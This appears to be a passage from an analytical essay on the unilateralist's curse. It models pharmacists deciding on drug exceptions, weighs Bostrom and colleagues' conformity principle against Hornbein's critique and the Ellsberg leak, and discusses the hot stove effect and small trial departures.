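Patients usually have less time. A vote by five pharmacists takes five judgments for every request. If they judge in turn and stop at the first refusal, a request worth −1 takes 1.2 judgments on average, while one worth +1 takes 3.6. Most requests for exceptions to a good rule are bad, so judging in turn saves a lot of work, but a patient who should get the drug has to wait for all five to agree. Sah and Stiglitz note this difference between saving effort and saving time. A committee whose members all judge at once takes the most effort but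 should cause the least delay.

For a request worth +1, a majority vote raises the chance of approval from 84% with one pharmacist to 97%. This gain disappears if waiting for the vote reduces the drug's value to the patient by more than about 13%. Someone who has run out of insulin over a holiday could lose far more than that. A pharmacist could give him enough for one day on her own authority and leave the rest to his doctor or her colleagues. That would limit any mistake to one day's insulin while keeping a patient who needs it safe until they decide.

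## When do the corrections block exceptions that should have been made?

A pharmacist who discounts her estimates properly still refuses about two thirds of the patients who deserve an exception, because she can't tell them apart from patients who only look deserving. That loss is worth accepting, since she does more good overall. The corrections do harm when they stop good exceptions without preventing enough bad ones to make up for it.

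### Ellsberg and the historical record

Bostrom and colleagues raise this objection against their own principle of conformity. They write that it isn't clear from history that following the principle would have made things better. Much of what people now regard as progress began with individuals whose contemporaries were hostile and whose institutions tried to stop them. In their 2013 version, they admit that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and given up his work on the theory that the earth orbits the sun, an implication they call "embarrassing".

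Their main example in 2016 is Daniel Ellsberg, an American defense analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers to the press in 1971. The Federal Judicial Center's *The Pentagon Papers in the Federal Courts* (2019) describes the papers as a top-secret, 47-volume history of American involvement in Vietnam commissioned by Defense Secretary Robert McNamara. Other people with security clearance could have leaked them too, and most presumably thought it would do more harm than good. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among these people, he would have expected to lose and so kept the papers secret.

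### The argument that the curse is mostly good

Hornbein (2020), in *The unilateralist's "curse" is mostly good*, uses the historical record to make a general case against the principle. Hornbein adds the examples of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm; Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Holocaust; Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands; and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery.

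He argues that many forces already discourage people from acting alone, and always will. People copy each other and are loyal to their friends and groups, and dissenters risk anything from lost funding to execution. Most important, he says, it is hard to work out better ways of doing things. He thinks a general principle of conformity would be "just one more source of drag on progress", and that in most areas acting alone does far more good than harm. In areas that need caution, such as weapons technology, he says people already understand the dangers, and well-meaning individuals are a small part of the problem. He concludes that anyone who wants to stop an act should have to point to a specific harm it would do.

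Hornbein's claim about most areas is in effect a claim about the prior mean. Suppose the typical departure is worth +1 instead of −1, with the same spread and errors. If any one of five people can act alone, they do about 1,030 units of good per 1,000 opportunities, compared with about 1,050 if they decide by majority vote. Acting alone therefore does a great deal of good, as Hornbein says. Voting is less than 2% better, and even a short delay could cancel that advantage. When the typical departure is worth −1, the same two procedures give −220 and +49. His advice therefore suits fields where most departures turn out well, but most departures from an established rule with a good record turn out badly.

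Hornbein's demand for arguments about specific harms is less convincing. The person who acts has often already heard those arguments and judged them outweighed, perhaps wrongly. The staff of *The Progressive* knew that publishing the hydrogen bomb's design might help other countries build one, and published it anyway. Still, Hornbein is right that the curse alone is not evidence that a given act is harmful. Someone who cites it should have some idea of how many people could have acted, how much their estimates vary, and how such acts usually turn out.

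### Are the successes just easier to remember?

Bostrom and colleagues reply that acting alone may look better in hindsight than it was. People may notice the successes more, perhaps because they were rarer but more extreme than the failures. Hornbein's list shows the problem, since he chose people who had turned out to be right. Most people have never heard of the doctors whose colleagues rightly rejected their theories.

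But if the successes really were more extreme, that also supports Hornbein's argument. Suppose that 95 of 100 people who act alone each do 1 unit of harm, and the other five each do 40 units of good. Together they do a net 105 units of good, although 95% of them were wrong. To judge whether acting alone has done more good than harm, historians would need the total value of all such acts, including the forgotten ones, and nobody has recorded them all.

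Several of the famous cases also don't fit the model. A reader's comment under Hornbein's essay points out that the curse assumes everyone wants the common good, and argues that this assumption fails for Galileo and the Pentagon Papers. It clearly fails for Tubman, who was not in an honest dispute with slaveholders about what would be best for everyone. Petrov fits better, because he and his superiors presumably all wanted to avoid a nuclear war over a false alarm. The cases that don't fit are poor evidence about disagreements between honest peers, but they are a reason to be wary of treating people with something to protect as peers.

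### Would a wider vote have approved the leak?

Another reply is that the imagined vote on the leak may have been too narrow. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that many outsiders might have voted for the leak. Gallup polling from 1971 gives this some support. It found that 57% of American adults had heard of the newspaper articles based on the leaked papers. Of those, 58% thought the newspapers had done the right thing and 30% the wrong thing.

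But *The Polls* (1971) describes a Harris survey in which 70% agreed that documents like these should stay unpublished if there was any doubt about national security, and 58% agreed that a democracy has to tell people the truth. A wider vote might have depended on how the question was worded. Gallup's respondents also knew that the articles had already appeared, while Ellsberg could not have shown voters the papers before a vote without leaking them.

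There was still good reason to look beyond the people with access. The pharmacists voting in the earlier example had chosen to stock the drug, so they were selected for favoring its use. Similarly, people with high-level clearance are presumably selected for their willingness to keep secrets. The same commenter adds that most of those who chose not to leak had been involved in what the papers revealed.

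A dissenter needs such a reason before he knows how each group would vote. If he keeps trying groups until one agrees with him, he is again selecting the most favorable estimate. A majority of five people with independent errors wrongly approves an exception worth −1 about 3% of the time. If he can consult four separate groups of five and follow whichever one agrees, the chance of wrongly approving it rises to 12%.

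Ellsberg first tried to get others to make the decision. According to the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *The Pentagon Papers*, he asked several antiwar senators to put the study into the Congressional Record or hold hearings on it, and none did. In the model, each refusal would be evidence that publishing was a bad idea. These refusals are weaker evidence, because a senator could have wanted the papers published but been unwilling to take the risk himself. Ellsberg's decision also wasn't final, because the *New York Times* still had to choose to publish. The Supreme Court then ruled 6–3 for the newspapers. Gallup notes that it did so because the government had not proved a threat to national security, which doesn't establish that the leak did good.

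### When two errors cancel out

The most troubling reply is that the curse may have done good. Bostrom and colleagues say that if people were otherwise too deferential, the curse may have brought the amount of independent action closer to the right level.

The next table shows how this can happen with the pharmacists. It gives the total effect over the usual 1,000 requests, which are worth −1 on average.

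| Estimate each pharmacist requires | One named pharmacist decides | Any one of five can approve | A majority of five must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 | −220 | +49 |
| 1 | +25 | +15 | +35 |
| 1.62 | +19 | +43 | +14 |

Suppose any one of the five can approve a request, and none of them has heard of either curse. They fear a reprimand, so they refuse unless their estimate is above 1.62. This happens to be the best threshold for people in their position, and they do 43 units of good.

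A manager who has read about the unilateralist's curse then introduces a majority vote. The pharmacists are still afraid, so the total falls to 14. If the manager instead removes the fear without adding the vote, the total falls to −220. The total rises only if the manager does both, and then only to 49. Bostrom and colleagues compare fixing one such error to wearing a new boot on the left foot and an old moccasin on the right.

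The fear helps here because it makes the pharmacists demand better evidence. If it instead silenced four of them whatever they thought, and the fifth took her estimates at face value, they would do 20 units of harm, the same as one pharmacist. One of the forces on Hornbein's list, the difficulty of finding better ways to do things, belongs in the prior rather than among the biases, because it is a reason to expect most departures to fail.

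Nobody seems to have measured whether people conform too much overall. Freitas-Groff, in *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?*, suggests that people may already conform by instinct about as much as the curse requires, so a deliberate principle would make them too cautious. Bostrom and colleagues think that scientists were probably too deferential before the Enlightenment but may not be now, since they win prizes for being original and first. Excess caution probably also varies between fields today. A pharmacist who could face criminal charges may be much too cautious, while newspapers that compete to publish first may not be too cautious at all.

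In the 2013 version, Bostrom and colleagues offer luck as another explanation for a good historical record. Many separate decisions to act alone may have amounted to one large bet on science and innovation, which happened to pay off. If so, people should adopt the principle despite its poor record. But the historical record would look the same if the curse had been offsetting a habit of deference that still exists, and in that case adopting the principle could make things worse.

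### Counting the same evidence twice

People can also become too cautious by applying every correction in full. The principle of conformity doesn't require this, and Bostrom and colleagues present their methods as alternatives to one another. In a comment under *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, its author describes allowing rationally for one's choice being decisive as one way to follow the principle.

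Suppose a pharmacist estimates the net benefit of granting a request at +2, and four colleagues could also grant it, each only if their own estimate is at least 1.62. Discounting for the prior lowers her estimate to +0.5. Her decision matters only if the other four would refuse, so she assumes they would, which lowers it to +0.13. She should still dispense. She then calls them and learns that all four have refused. Her estimate should stay at +0.13, because she had already assumed this. If she lowers it again, she counts the four refusals twice, gets −0.05, and turns the patient away.

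If her colleagues tell her their estimates, she should use those instead of assuming that they would refuse. She should still combine the estimates with the prior, but count the prior only once.

If all five pharmacists discount for the prior, allow for being decisive, and then hold a majority vote as if they had done neither, they do 14 units of good (bottom right of the table). They would have done 43 without the vote, or 49 by voting on their unadjusted estimates.

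Part of the loss occurs because each pharmacist weighs the prior against her own estimate alone, when the group should weigh it once against all five estimates together. The rest comes from the allowance each makes for being decisive, which assumes that the other four would refuse. In a majority vote, her choice decides the outcome when the other four are split two against two, and that split is not evidence that she is mistaken.

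Under a majority vote, the total is highest, at about 56, when each pharmacist approves only if her estimate is at least about 0.3. The pharmacists could instead take their estimates at face value and require four approvals, for a total of 53. Either method allows for the prior, so using both would make them too strict. A single named pharmacist should still discount her estimate for the prior. But nobody else can act if she refuses, so she has no reason to allow for being decisive, and doing so would reduce her total from 25 to 19.

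### Exceptions that nobody tries

Too much caution can last a long time because people seldom find out what a refused exception would have achieved. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, studied a general form of this problem, which they called the hot stove effect. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* explains the name: a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid may never go near another, even a cold one. People who repeat what has worked tend to abandon options that at first look worse than they are. According to Denrell and March, this biases them against risky and new options in particular.

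Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, gives an example in which someone tries an option twice. The option's results average zero in the long run, with a standard deviation of 1. If her first two results average above zero, she tries it ten more times; otherwise, she tries it only once more. The average of all her results has an expected value of −0.14 and is negative 59% of the time. Bad early results have more influence than good ones because she collects fewer later results to dilute them.

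Careful reasoning only partly solves this. Denrell shows that Bayesian learners with a correct prior are right on average, but most still end up too pessimistic. In his example, half the options are worth less than zero, but 53% of the learners come to believe that their option is. When the results vary more, the figure rises to 58%.

A pharmacist has some protection if her records include the patients she refuses, since her estimates for all patients average −1, the correct prior mean. But suppose her supervisor thinks she is soft-hearted and overrates every request by 1, so that the typical request is really worth −2. His theory predicts the same estimates, so only the outcomes of exceptions could show who is right.

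If the supervisor sets the policy, she can dispense only when her estimate is above 3, which happens about twice in 1,000 requests. If he is wrong, those two patients will do about 1 unit better on average than he expects. But requests with the same estimate typically vary in value by about 0.7, so two cases are weak evidence. Meanwhile, her exceptions do about 3 units of good a year instead of 25. A supervisor who was too lenient could find evidence of his mistake every week if he followed up the patients.

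Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *The road not taken*, tested whether mistaken beliefs persist in this way. People drew balls from two bags with identical contents, after a first phase designed to make one bag look better. They then made 84 choices of their own. The false belief faded when they could win money, and also when they could only lose money but losses were common. When losses were rare, people still thought at the end that the bags differed by about 7 percentage points, compared with 9 at the start. That last group most resembles pharmacists following a rule that usually keeps them out of trouble, though the effect was small.

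A lack of feedback is probably not the only cause. In *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, people adapted more slowly when an option got better than when it got worse, even when they saw the results of the option they hadn't chosen. A supervisor might therefore be slow to relax a policy even with good records.

### Small departures as tests

Some of the missing evidence is available without making new exceptions. A pharmacist who turns away the man with the photograph can call the hospital the next morning to find out whether the prescription was real. Countries that already allow an exception, as Israel does for some repeat prescriptions, can also study how their patients fare.

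If the pharmacist and her supervisor can learn only by departing from the rule, they could agree on a small trial. In a year, about 76 requests have estimates between 1 and 3, where she would dispense and he would refuse. She thinks these are worth +0.3 on average, and he thinks −0.7. Suppose they choose 20 of them by lot, supply a tenth of the usual amount, and follow up the patients. If they can tell from this what the full amount would have done, the average of the 20 results will typically be within 0.2 of the truth, close enough to show which of them is right. If he is right, the trial does about 1.4 units of harm. If she is right, changing the policy gains about 22 units a year.

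This works only if a small supply does proportionately little harm and shows what a larger one would do. That is plausible for a blood pressure drug, but giving someone one night's worth of opioids reveals little about what they would do with a month's worth.

They should also fix the number of patients in advance. Denrell notes that the bias he describes doesn't arise when people decide beforehand how many times to try something. Stopping after one bad result could bring back the hot stove effect. If she chose the 20 requests that appealed to her most, her errors would again influence the selection. The pharmacies in a town should agree on one joint trial, since otherwise the most optimistic pharmacist would decide whether it happened.

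Tests of this kind protect people much less when nobody can undo the act. Ellsberg, for example, could have released one of the 47 volumes first, but he could not have taken it back. Another commenter under Hornbein's essay argues that people need to guard against the curse more strongly over time because technology increasingly has global and irreversible effects. Denrell and March also warn that people who avoid rejecting good options too early become more likely to persist with bad ones, which is worse when the damage is permanent.
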